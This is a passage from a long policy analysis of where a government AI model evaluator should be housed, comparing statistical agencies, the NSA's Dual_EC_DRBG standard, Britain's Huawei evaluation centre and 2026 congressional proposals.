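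After the ruling, Congress can no longer count on being able to protect the head of an American AI evaluator from dismissal, which was one of the main benefits an independent agency could have offered. An evaluator without even the board's power to subpoena evidence might argue that it holds no executive power at all, but after *Brown* that would be a risky basis for an agency. Other parts of the 1974 design, such as the department's duty to answer and the budget request that goes straight to Congress, do not depend on protection from dismissal.

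### Statisticians inside the Commerce Department

The Census Bureau counts the population and measures much of the economy. The Bureau of Economic Analysis calculates gross domestic product (GDP). Both belong to the Commerce Department, whose secretary usually wants the figures to look good. Investors around the world still rely on the figures, largely because the secretary has very little say over when or how they appear.

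Some of the current rules stem from a dispute during the Nixon administration. In early 1971, a statistician at the Labor Department's Bureau of Labor Statistics called a fall in unemployment only marginally significant, while the labor secretary celebrated it. The administration soon ended the bureau's monthly press briefings. The White House budget office later issued directives that separated the statisticians' releases from politicians' comments on them.

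The directive for the most important economic figures dates from 1985. Agencies publish a calendar of release dates for the year ahead and keep to it. The president receives the figures shortly beforehand through the Council of Economic Advisers, under embargo. The 1985 text made other officials wait an hour after publication before commenting, so that the public heard the statisticians' account first. The rules do not guarantee compliance. In June 2018 Trump, who had been told the new jobs figures the night before, tweeted 69 minutes before their release that he was looking forward to seeing them. Traders inferred that the figures were good, and bond yields rose.

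Publishing on fixed dates helps protect bad news because people notice when a report is missing. On 30 April 2025 the Bureau of Economic Analysis announced that the economy had shrunk at an annual rate of 0.3% in the first quarter. This was unwelcome to Lutnick, who had suggested a few weeks earlier that government spending be separated from GDP. The bureau still published the report on schedule and used the ordinary definition. In June 2026 officials told the US center, which is in the same department, to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The center had no release calendar, so there was no scheduled date on which people would have noticed a missing report.

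The budget office went further in a regulation that took effect in December 2024. It applies to 16 recognised statistical agencies and units, and spells out duties that Congress set in a 2018 law: to be relevant and timely, credible and accurate, objective, and worthy of the trust of the people who supply data. Parent departments must support this work. The statistical agency, not its parent department, decides what data to collect, which methods to use, and when and how to publish the results. The regulation does not protect the heads of these agencies from dismissal.

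Political pressure can still reach staff despite formal rules. In January 2021, whistleblowers at the Census Bureau told the Commerce Department's inspector general that political appointees were pushing staff to release figures on immigrants without legal status before the data were ready. The director stopped the work and left office within days. Formal rules helped mainly because career staff knew what normal practice was and could complain to someone outside the chain of command.

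These rules would need some adapting for AI. Unemployment figures can be published every month, but developers release models on no fixed schedule. A law could require the evaluator to publish a short result within, say, 30 days of a model's public release. It could allow a secret annex for attack methods, and let the evaluator or an outside panel decide what to withhold, instead of the minister.

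Confidentiality is the harder problem. Businesses give statistical agencies sensitive data partly because the law forbids the agencies to reveal who supplied what. The agencies publish totals that combine data from thousands of companies, which conceals each company's figures. An AI evaluator's findings usually concern one model from one company, and hiding the name would remove most of the findings' value to customers. Developers sometimes volunteer for tests with public, named results, as they have for NIST's face recognition tests, but they might not do so for a test of biological weapons knowledge.

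### The jobs report of August 2025

The American rules faced their most severe recent test in the Labor Department. On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump called the figures rigged, without offering evidence, and dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. Commissioners have four-year terms, but no law prevented the president from ending one early.

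Large revisions are unwelcome, but they ordinarily happen because the bureau publishes a first estimate before all the employers it surveys have replied, then revises it twice as late answers arrive. Career staff compile the figures, and the commissioner sees them only when they are essentially complete. William Beach, who ran the bureau during Trump's first term, called the dismissal groundless.

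If Trump fired McEntarfer to get more favorable numbers, it didn't work. Her deputy took over, and the next report showed only 22,000 new jobs in August and revised June's small gain to a loss. Four days later the bureau announced that its annual check against unemployment insurance records would probably remove 911,000 jobs from its count for the year to March 2025. Trump's first choice for the new commissioner, the economist E.J. Antoni, had suggested suspending the monthly report. The White House withdrew his nomination at the end of September, and in January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist at the bureau.

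The monthly series has no official unemployment rate for October 2025 because a government shutdown prevented the bureau from interviewing households. This gap was unrelated to the dismissal.

Surveys for the American Statistical Association found that the share of American adults who trusted federal statistics fell from 57% in June 2025 to 52% in September. The timing fits the dismissal, but the fall could have other causes, including Trump's accusation that the numbers were false. People who believed the accusation and people who were appalled by it both had a reason to trust the next report less. The fall doesn't prove that anybody tampered with the data.

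The rules therefore protected the figures but not the person in charge of them. This worked because hundreds of people collect and check the data using published methods, and other sources, such as tax records and private payroll surveys, would eventually expose a false number. An AI evaluator has a much smaller staff and often no such outside check, so a new head could more easily distort its conclusions.

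### Britain's law of 2007

Britain chose separation for its statisticians. Until 2008 the Office for National Statistics answered to Treasury ministers, even though its figures helped the public judge those ministers' performance. The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 put the office under a new UK Statistics Authority, which reports to Parliament. The authority also checks whether other departments' statistics follow a code of practice, and it can rebuke ministers in public. In 2017 its chair, David Norgrove, wrote to the foreign secretary, Boris Johnson, calling his claim about Britain's payments to the European Union a "clear misuse of official statistics".

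The act left one weakness in place by letting ministers keep early access to figures. New rules in 2008 reduced this access to 24 hours, but statisticians still complained that ministers could use the time to prepare their version of events. Moving the agency had not solved this problem. The Office for National Statistics solved it for its own releases in 2017, nine years after the separation, with a rule that ended early access.

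Surveys before and after the reform seem to show a remarkable change.

| Year | Who gave the answer | Statement | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | All respondents | Official figures are produced without political interference | 17% |
| 2023 | Respondents able to give a view | The office's statistics are free from political interference | 72% |

Most of this gap may come from differences between the questions. The earlier survey's question was about "official figures" in general, which many people would take to include anything a minister quotes, while the later survey's question was specifically about the statistical office. The later percentage also excludes people without an opinion. If they made up a third of the public, 72% of the rest would be only 48% of everybody. The earlier survey took place two years after the invasion of Iraq, when trust in government claims was unusually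 low. No comparable group of statisticians stayed under the Treasury, so nobody can say how trust would have changed without the act.

The reform probably had some effect, since the later surveys found consistently high trust among people who knew enough to answer. But independence did not guarantee good statistics. By 2023 so few households were answering the office's main labour survey that it had to suspend the results for a time. The office had let the survey deteriorate without any interference from ministers, and an independent AI evaluator with too few testers could fail in the same way.

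### Whom the public wants to test AI

Surveys about AI testing give critics of economic ministries some support, though less than the headline figures suggest. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, surveyed 3,128 US adults in the spring of 2025. In that survey, 72% said independent experts should carry out safety tests of AI systems, more than chose the government or the companies.

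The question was about who should do the testing, and people may answer differently when asked whose results they would believe. "Independent experts" is also an appealing phrase that doesn't name a particular institution. Respondents could have had in mind a university, a private laboratory or the staff of NIST, who are experts but work for the commerce secretary. The result shows that Americans do not want companies to test their own systems, but it provides almost no evidence about which department should house a government evaluator.

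A British poll is more directly relevant to the worry about mission conflict. The Ada Lovelace Institute reported in December 2025 that 84% of the public feared the government would put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest when regulating AI. But the poll was about regulation, and few respondents are likely to have known that the UK's AI Security Institute existed, let alone which minister it answered to.

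A more useful survey would show people the same reassuring test result and vary only the named source: a commerce department, the prime minister's office, an independent agency or the developer. It could then add that the source had to publish every result by a fixed date, and measure whether this changed opinions more than naming a different source did.

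## Security agencies as evaluators of encryption and Huawei equipment

People who test AI models for hacking ability or knowledge of biological weapons often handle state secrets, so some officials want security agencies to house them. Such agencies have examined civilian technology before, with very different results. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, supplied part of an encryption standard that many cryptographers now regard as sabotaged. Its British counterpart, GCHQ, oversaw the testing of equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and published unwelcome findings for years.

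### The case for and against a security home

Intelligence agencies know which networks hostile states are trying to enter and where the attackers get stuck, so their staff can judge whether an AI model would give those attackers anything new. They also have staff with security clearances and computers secure enough to protect an unreleased model from theft. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack the best models and handle an encryption emergency. The US center's 40 or more evaluations suggest this is an exaggeration, but the center's staff is a tiny fraction of the tens of thousands of people who work in the compound that holds the NSA's headquarters.

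In May 2026 the White House's national cyber director proposed a testing center under the director of national intelligence. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, as saying it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking and defence. Himes also wanted the Commerce Department involved. His argument is for giving intelligence agencies early access, which an evaluator in any department could provide.

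A security agency is also further from trade promotion. Its director does not have to persuade OpenAI to build a data centre, and finding hazards is close to the agency's ordinary work. But as a customer of AI companies, it has its own reasons to please them. A presidential directive of June 2026 required intelligence and defence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with industry and to give their staff the most advanced models without delay, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

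Critics object first to the secrecy. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that the order giving the NSA a central role in AI testing does not require an unclassified summary for Congress or involve Congress's auditors. Hickok grants that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. But drug and vehicle regulators publish their criteria, and their records eventually reach courts and journalists. Hickok also doubts that many foreign governments would trust an AI system because the NSA had certified it.

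A security agency that breaks into foreign computers faces a conflict that an economic ministry does not. A flaw in widely used software endangers the public, but the agency can also use it, so it must choose between telling the manufacturer, who will repair the flaw, and keeping quiet. The same choice arises with an AI model that is unusually good at finding such flaws.

Security agencies may also take a narrow view of risk. In *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, Uren (2026) argues that the government should use their expertise but not put them in charge of assessing models, because AI affects the whole economy and the NSA does not specialise in biological or chemical weapons. The benchmark the president ordered in June measures only hacking ability.

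These interests make a security agency's statements hard to interpret. Listeners can allow for a growth ministry's known bias towards reassurance. But a security agency might exaggerate a threat that justifies its budget or play down a flaw that it is exploiting, and outsiders often cannot tell which motive is influencing it.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker cannot guess. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four methods for generating them, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It relied on two public constants, and the standard did not explain how the values it supplied had been chosen.

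A toy version in ordinary arithmetic shows why this mattered. Suppose the constants are 5 and 10, and the generator starts with the secret number 7. It raises 5 to the power of 7, divides by 23 and releases the remainder, 17. It then raises 10 to the power of 7, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder, 14, as its next secret. An outsider sees only the 17, but whoever chose the constants may know that 5 cubed leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 23. That person can cube 17, divide by 23 and get a remainder of 14, which is the generator's new secret. From then on they can predict every number it produces.

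With numbers this small, anyone could find the relation by trial and error. The real generator used points on an elliptic curve, and in 2006 nobody knew a practical way to work out the relation between two such points. But someone who chose the points could easily have built the relation in and kept a record of it.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described this possibility at a cryptography conference in 2007. They did not accuse the NSA of anything, since the published constants look the same whether or not anyone holds the secret. The generator was also suspicious because it was far slower than the other three in the standard, and researchers had already found that its output was not quite random. There was also a well-known way to remove the doubt, by deriving the constants from a published starting value with a procedure that anyone could repeat.

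In October 2004, before publication, NIST cryptographer John Kelsey asked where one of the generator's constants came from. A consultant on the draft replied that the NSA had rejected a more open way of generating it, and that he was not allowed to discuss this in public. Kelsey later acknowledged in *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG* (2014) that NIST had many reasons to reject or modify the generator.

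#### The leaks and the withdrawal

NIST kept Dual_EC_DRBG in the standard for six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had used its influence to get a hidden weakness into the standard, citing documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. NIST promptly advised people to stop using the generator and reopened the standard for comment. In April 2014, it removed the generator from the draft revision.

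The evidence of sabotage is strong but circumstantial. Nobody has published the secret relation between the constants, and the NSA has never admitted to having it. In 2015 Michael Wertheimer, the agency's former research director, said it was regrettable that the NSA had not dropped the generator after the 2007 warning.

An agency that weakens a standard cannot be sure that it alone will benefit. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that an intruder had altered the software in some of its products. Juniper had used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own constant, and outside researchers found that someone had secretly replaced that constant. Anyone who knew how the new constant related to the generator's other constant could probably read customers' encrypted traffic.

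#### The 2014 review

NIST's director asked an existing advisory committee to review how the institute made its encryption standards. The committee recruited seven experts, including Vint Cerf of Google and Ron Rivest of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each wrote a separate report because federal advisory committee law did not allow a joint one. According to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*, their main finding was that NIST had ignored warnings about the generator because it lacked in-house expertise in some areas of cryptography and trusted the NSA too much.

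*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, keep better public records of how it develops standards and hold open competitions where possible. The committee accepted that NIST might ask the NSA for advice, but said NIST must be able to assess that advice and "reject it when warranted". The committee also told NIST's managers to seek changes to the requirement to work with the NSA wherever it hindered their independence. NIST adopted new procedures in March 2016 after two rounds of public comment.

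The committee did not recommend taking NIST out of the Commerce Department, and the affair gave it no reason to. No commerce secretary is known to have asked for the generator, and no company's commercial interest explains why it was in the standard. NIST's credibility suffered because it relied on a security agency whose work it could not properly check. An independent NIST with the same staff and legal duty to consult the NSA would have suffered much the same damage.

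The US center now collaborates on evaluations with part of the same agency, the NSA's AI Security Center, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government. The US center needs the NSA's help for classified tests, and a small team that cannot repeat the NSA's work has to take the results on trust, so the committee's advice about staff applies to the US center as well.

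### The Huawei centre

Huawei began supplying equipment for British telephone networks in 2005, and British officials worried that China might use it to spy on or disrupt them. In 2010 the company and the government agreed to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where security-cleared staff would examine Huawei's products. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff. It also gave them the source code, the human-readable instructions from which engineers build the software, which is deeper access than most government testers have had to a foreign company's products.

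In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government responded by creating an oversight board chaired by a senior GCHQ official. When GCHQ opened the National Cyber Security Centre in 2016, its head took over as chair. Officials, telephone companies and Huawei also had seats. Ernst & Young audited each year whether the evaluation centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, and Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* notes that the 2020 audit found no major concern.

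The board reported every year to a senior official in the Cabinet Office, and the government published the reports. Their main conclusion became less favorable over time.

| Published | The board's conclusion about risks to national security |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Britain had sufficiently mitigated any risks |
| July 2018 | Only "limited assurance" that it had sufficiently mitigated them all |
| March 2019 | Only "limited assurance" that it could sufficiently mitigate them in the long term |
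| October 2020 | Still only "limited assurance" about the long term |

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, published in July 2018, used the phrase "limited assurance" about the past year. The 2019 report used it about the future, which was worse for Huawei because customers keep network equipment for many years.

#### The faults

The centre's staff read source code, but the equipment runs a compiled version that people cannot easily read. To confirm that the two match, testers rebuild the program from the source code and check that the result matches the file on the equipment. Huawei's process for building software was so disorderly that the staff often couldn't do this, and they might spend months examining code without knowing whether British networks were running it. AI evaluators face a similar difficulty when a developer changes a model between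 the test and the release.

According to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), the 2019 report described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence. One product for mobile phone masts contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. When researchers find a flaw in such a library, engineers have to fix every affected copy and can easily miss some. The same product had more than 600 calls to functions that copy data in memory without adequate safety checks, a common cause of exploitable bugs. Huawei had also made no material progress on the problems described in the previous year's report.

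The board attributed these defects to poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. Huawei (2019) said the report confirmed that its technology had no "backdoors", or deliberate hidden ways in. The board had not confirmed this, because it could not show that there were no other defects, and in badly written code a deliberate flaw can look like a mistake.

#### Why GCHQ could publish

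Several features of the arrangement made publication easier. The reports dealt with the quality of Huawei's code, so GCHQ could describe the problems without revealing its intelligence sources or telling attackers how to exploit a particular flaw. Publication also helped GCHQ protect British networks, because telephone companies needed to know about the faults and Huawei was more likely to fix them under public pressure. People expected a report every year, so they would have noticed if one was missing.

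The 2018 conclusion was also awkward for GCHQ, which had defended the arrangement for years and now had to say it provided less assurance than before. That makes the finding easier to believe. The agency was also not simply providing arguments for a ban, since British security officials still thought they could manage the risk in early 2019, when the American government was pressing its allies to exclude Huawei.

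Huawei's nationality almost certainly helped too. No British minister's reputation depended on the company's success, although ministers wanted cheap broadband and good trade relations with China. The government published no comparable reports on Ericsson or Nokia, Huawei's main rivals in Europe, so readers could not tell how much worse Huawei's code was than theirs. The US center's recent reports have a similar gap, since every model assessment it has published since June 2026 covers a Chinese model.

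Security agencies sometimes publicise flaws in domestic products. In January 2020 the NSA announced that it had told Microsoft about a serious flaw in the way Windows checked digital certificates, instead of keeping the flaw secret for its own use. But this was a single flaw, and Microsoft released a fix the same day. An American agency would have found it much harder to publish a yearly verdict on Microsoft's competence.

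Huawei accepted this scrutiny because it wanted to keep selling to British telephone companies, and the government could make that difficult. An American AI developer has less to lose in Britain, and a government has less leverage over a company whose products its own agencies want to use.

By 2020 the centre had spent nine years testing Huawei equipment in Banbury, but its findings did not directly decide what happened to the company in Britain. In January that year the government let Huawei keep a limited role in new mobile networks, despite two "limited assurance" reports. In July ministers ordered operators to remove its equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because new US Commerce Department sanctions restricted its supply of chips and made its future products harder to assess.

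### How the two cases differ

| | Dual_EC_DRBG | Huawei centre |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders could see | The method and its constants, but not how the NSA had chosen them | The board's conclusions and examples of faults, but not the source code |
| Who could check the work | Any cryptographer | Security-cleared staff, with auditors checking only the centre's independence |
| Competing interests | The NSA also breaks foreign codes | Huawei paid for the centre, and GCHQ also spies on foreign networks |
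| What followed a warning | NIST kept the generator for more than six years | The board lowered its assurance and told the public |

Outsiders could check far more of the encryption standard than of the Huawei evaluations in Banbury, yet the Huawei reports proved more reliable. Shumow and Ferguson needed only the standard's published text to find the possible weakness, but NIST had no duty to answer them or explain why it kept the generator. In Banbury, outsiders had to trust the examiners, and the main protection was that GCHQ wanted accurate findings. A faulty mobile phone mast in Britain endangered networks that GCHQ was supposed to protect, and this apparently mattered more to the agency than any use it might have had for the same faults abroad.

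In the Dual_EC_DRBG case, the NSA was supposed to protect American communications, but the standard was also used around the world, including by people whose messages the agency wanted to read. Security agencies are therefore better evaluators of equipment that could be used against their own country than of technology they would like to use against others, and advanced AI models fall into both categories.

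### Security agencies and AI models in 2025 and 2026

Congress gave intelligence agencies some AI testing duties in the defence act for the 2026 financial year. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* summarises a provision that requires the agencies' chief AI officer to set testing standards and provide secure places to evaluate models. The agencies need such tests to decide what they can safely use, regardless of who evaluates models for the public.

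By April 2026 the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos, although the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, had blacklisted the company. In August, Defense One cited a New York Times report that the NSA was testing the model on the defences of American military networks, and testing how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that month, "We want access to all the models", but did not name the companies involved.

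The same agency therefore helps decide which models are dangerous while exploring how to use them against other countries. These tasks can support each other, because people who attack networks for a living are good at recognising dangerous tools. But an agency that values a model as a weapon may want to delay its release for reasons unrelated to public safety, or keep quiet about the flaws the model finds.

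Being part of a security agency has not guaranteed access to AI models either. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 in June, during the Commerce Department's export dispute with Anthropic.

Executive Order 14409 lets developers choose whether to give the government early access, but the NSA decides whether their model is a "covered frontier model". Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that the NSA decides this with "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). His colleague Neil Chilson accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works", according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*.

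Chilson's distinction is useful because attackers might learn something from the test questions but would learn little from a description of who runs the tests, how long they take and how a developer can dispute the outcome. The Huawei board published its membership, procedures and conclusions while keeping the source code and technical details secret. The White House has kept even the procedures of its AI testing framework secret.

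VandeHei reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compared this to a secret regulatory regime. The order states that its testing provisions do not authorise any compulsory licensing or approval of new models. If the report is right, the government has gained some of a regulator's power without published rules or a way to appeal.

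#### The encryption warning of December 2026

The same report describes a case that, like Dual_EC_DRBG, involves the NSA and weaknesses in encryption. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA and the US center that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. In early December the NSA publicly urged organisations to move to newer encryption and issued guidance on how to do so. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but said the findings posed no immediate threat.

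Three days later, the NSA disputed that it was slowing AI down, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research on encryption, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*.

Supporters of housing evaluators in a security agency can reasonably count this as a success. Rival companies shared very sensitive results with the government, nobody leaked them for months, and the NSA then told the public how to protect itself. However, the companies also told the US center, so they evidently did not need a security agency to confide in the government.

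The episode also shows the conflict of interest. The country's main codebreaking agency learned months before the public that some encryption might be weaker than believed. A pause in research could protect everyone while they changed their systems, but it would also suit an agency already reading messages protected by the old ones. There is no public evidence that the NSA exploited the findings, but after Dual_EC_DRBG, foreign governments have some reason to ask whether it did, and they cannot check the answer.

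Britain has kept its AI evaluator more separate from its intelligence agencies. The UK institute turned towards security in 2025 but did not move under GCHQ. In April 2026, when the institute still belonged to the technology department, British intelligence had access to Mythos through it, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). A security agency can therefore examine a model without housing the evaluator.

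*After Mythos*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, suggests a similar division for the United States, in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would collect classified information about threats and the US center would handle reports from companies and outside evaluators. This would keep at least part of the work in a body that can publish. But it would repeat the arrangement between NIST and the NSA that failed in 2006, unless the center had enough experts of its own to tell when the intelligence agencies were wrong.

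## Proposals for a different home for the US center

No law sets out the US center's duties, so a commerce secretary can rename it, narrow its work or close it. Members of Congress have made several proposals to change that, most of which would leave the center in the Commerce Department. None had become law by early December 2026.

### The comparison of 2024

In April 2024, four months before the center signed its first agreements with developers, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for preventing biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber disasters involving AI. Developers would have needed a licence to release the most powerful models. The senators did not choose who would issue the licences but compared three options. A committee of agencies, like the one that screens foreign investment, could draw on each agency's specialists. An existing department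 would already have staff. Commerce had NIST and the export control bureau, while Energy had supercomputers and long experience with nuclear secrets. The third option was a new agency.

By December the senators had settled on Commerce. The U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have created an AI Safety Review Office and an under secretary of commerce for AI safety, a rank that normally requires Senate confirmation. The bill lapsed a few weeks later when that Congress ended. The senators had cited export controls as a reason to choose Commerce, but that argument is harder to make since the department used them against Anthropic in June 2026.

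### A legal basis at NIST

The AI Security and Innovation Act would keep the center at NIST and write it into law for five years. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would have the commerce secretary appoint the director. The center would still test unreleased models under voluntary agreements, and the bill expressly denies the director any power to regulate or enforce.

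The bill gives no reason for placing the center at NIST. The main argument for the bill is stability. Transformer expects a legal basis to make the center harder for a hostile administration to eliminate and more attractive to recruits. A separate Senate bill, described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*, would also establish the center at NIST.

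The House bill would help with one of the center's problems in 2026, its minor role in the decisions about Mythos and Fable. It would require the White House to include the director in any interagency discussion of AI policy and let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The center would stay where it is but gain the kind of access that the British institute got by moving.

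The provisions on publication are weaker. The director "may" publish an evaluation, so the decision is the director's, but nothing stops the secretary from dismissing the director over that decision. Information that a developer supplies could become public only with the developer's consent. A developer could argue that this covers the results of tests on a model it lent to the center, which would let it block the publication of unfavorable results.

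The same clause forbids any government body from using the information a company supplies to regulate that company's related activities. Developers might show testers more if they knew that the export control bureau could not use it against them. But if the testers found something alarming in an unreleased model, the clause could also prevent the rest of the government from acting on it. Congress would have to decide whether better access is worth that risk. An exception for grave dangers would make the clause less reassuring to developers.

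Under the committee's text of the bill, the commerce secretary "may" study moving the center out of NIST but doesn't have to, although *Transformer* describes the bill as calling for the study. The study would compare only homes within Commerce, either in another of the department's agencies or as a new agency of its own. Any study would go to Congress within 30 days.

### Out of NIST but still in Commerce

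Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan went further in a draft published in June 2026. Their draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would direct the commerce secretary to set up the center and appoint its director, without placing it in NIST. The center would license private auditors, called independent verification organizations. Large developers would have to hire one, but would not have to follow its recommendations. Developers would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days, and those that broke the rules could face fines of up to $1 million a day.

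The draft gives no reason for moving the center out of NIST. One possible reason is that a center that licensed auditors and referred companies for prosecution might damage the rest of the laboratory's relationship with companies, which bring their products to NIST partly because it can't punish them.

The draft lists 27 duties for this center, including detecting fake images, looking for ways to use AI against fraud and listing occupations that need more training. Tirole's warning about agencies that take on too much applies whichever department the center belongs to. The center could also charge fees to auditors and large developers and spend them without waiting for Congress. That would protect it from budget cuts but make it depend on the industry for part of its income.

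The draft lost the support of most Democrats because it also restricted state AI laws, and its sponsors began to introduce parts of it separately. On 23 July they introduced the part on frontier models as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would put a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, appointed by the secretary, in charge of licensing auditors. The audits would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years.

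The commerce secretary could also suspend the release, development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but would not need their agreement. A final order would have to include a written account of the facts and reasons. The public got less than that when Lutnick acted against Fable and Mythos. Oddly, the secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment only if the department had already published methods that bear on the danger, so a department that had published nothing could act without one.

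Under the bill, auditors licensed by the under secretary would also judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A department that promotes the industry has an interest in a generous estimate of those benefits.

The bill does not mention the US center. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the earlier draft had given the center $100 million a year and special hiring powers, whereas the bill does little more than define the new under secretary. It expresses doubt that another office in Commerce would be an improvement. One argument for the split is that NIST could keep testing by agreement while another office handled enforcement, although the same secretary would appoint the heads of both.

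### Energy, State or War

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a program in the Energy Department. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) names no separate head, so the energy secretary would be in charge. The bill includes by far the strongest right of access of any of these proposals. Developers of the largest models would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released such a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

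A developer that cooperated fully could release a model even if it had done badly in the tests, so the bill would not create a licence in the usual sense. The testing would be classified, developers would receive formal reports, and Congress would receive a plan for permanent oversight that summarised the results. The bill does not require the department to tell the public how a particular model did. The plan could also recommend a new agency, so the sponsors evidently had not settled on Energy as the permanent home for oversight.

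Hawley and Blumenthal's bill does not explain why they chose Energy. An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, made the case by listing the department's resources: 17 national laboratories, more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and the classified computers that support the nuclear stockpile. These resources would be very useful for testing whether a model can help design a weapon. But the same bill says the department should play a leading role in making the most of AI, and the department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Energy would therefore have its own mission conflict, because it would be a heavy user of the technology it was testing and a partner of the companies that make it.

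Some lawmakers have also considered the State Department and the War Department, as the Defense Department is now called, according to two people who described talks in the House Science Committee to *Transformer*. The lawmakers were concerned about conflicting missions within Commerce. State has diplomatic expertise, which matters if countries are to accept one another's tests, but it has no comparable laboratories and also represents American interests abroad. The War Department has expertise in military uses of AI. But it is also a large customer, the parent of the NSA and the department that blacklisted Anthropic, so at least one leading developer would have reason to worry about its neutrality.

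The practical objection to all three suggestions is that a move would take time, lose the center staff and damage its relations with companies. The center has agreements with five developers, which a new parent department would probably want to renegotiate. It is also short of senior people, having recently lost Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety. Some remaining staff might not want to work for a weapons department.

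A move need not interrupt the center's work for long, since the UK institute was testing a new OpenAI model within two months of its own move. But the UK institute moved as a whole and had the prime minister's support. Moving the US center to another department would almost certainly require Congress to transfer the funding, and staff could spend months not knowing who would employ them.

### A privately run laboratory

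The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes keeping Commerce as the sponsor but putting much of the work outside the government. The laboratory would be a federally funded research and development center, which a department pays for and a university, non-profit or company runs under a long-term contract. The California Institute of Technology runs NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory this way. The proposed AI laboratory could not compel developers to do anything.

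The main reason for this arrangement is pay. According to the plan, new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the usual government pay limit, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much. A laboratory's employees are not civil servants, so the limit does not apply to them. The AI Security and Innovation Act addresses the same problem less generously, letting the secretary hire up to 15 experts at salaries no higher than the vice-president's. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap on the number of experts but withdrew it.

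The proposal keeps the laboratory tied to the Commerce Department because nearly two-fifths of the recommendations in Trump's AI Action Plan involve that department. Experts quoted in the proposal advise sponsors to set the research goals and let the laboratory decide how to meet them. The operator normally chooses the director, often subject to the sponsor's approval. The sponsor supplies the money and decides whether to renew the contract. It also needs enough experts of its own to judge the laboratory's work, a job the proposal would give to the US center.

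This arrangement would protect the tests better than the choice of what to test. A commerce secretary could not easily order a researcher at a university-run laboratory to change a score, but could leave an awkward subject out of next year's goals. The plan lists freedom to publish as an attraction for researchers, and the contract would have to specify whether they could publish a bad result for a named American model. Contracts also do not prevent interference. The Energy Department increased oversight of its laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, which led to complaints of micromanagement.

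The federation also wants the laboratory to support export promotion, export controls and trade negotiations, so the laboratory would take on Commerce's conflicting missions as well as its funding. A contract limited to evaluation would avoid this, though it might be harder to persuade a commerce secretary to accept it.

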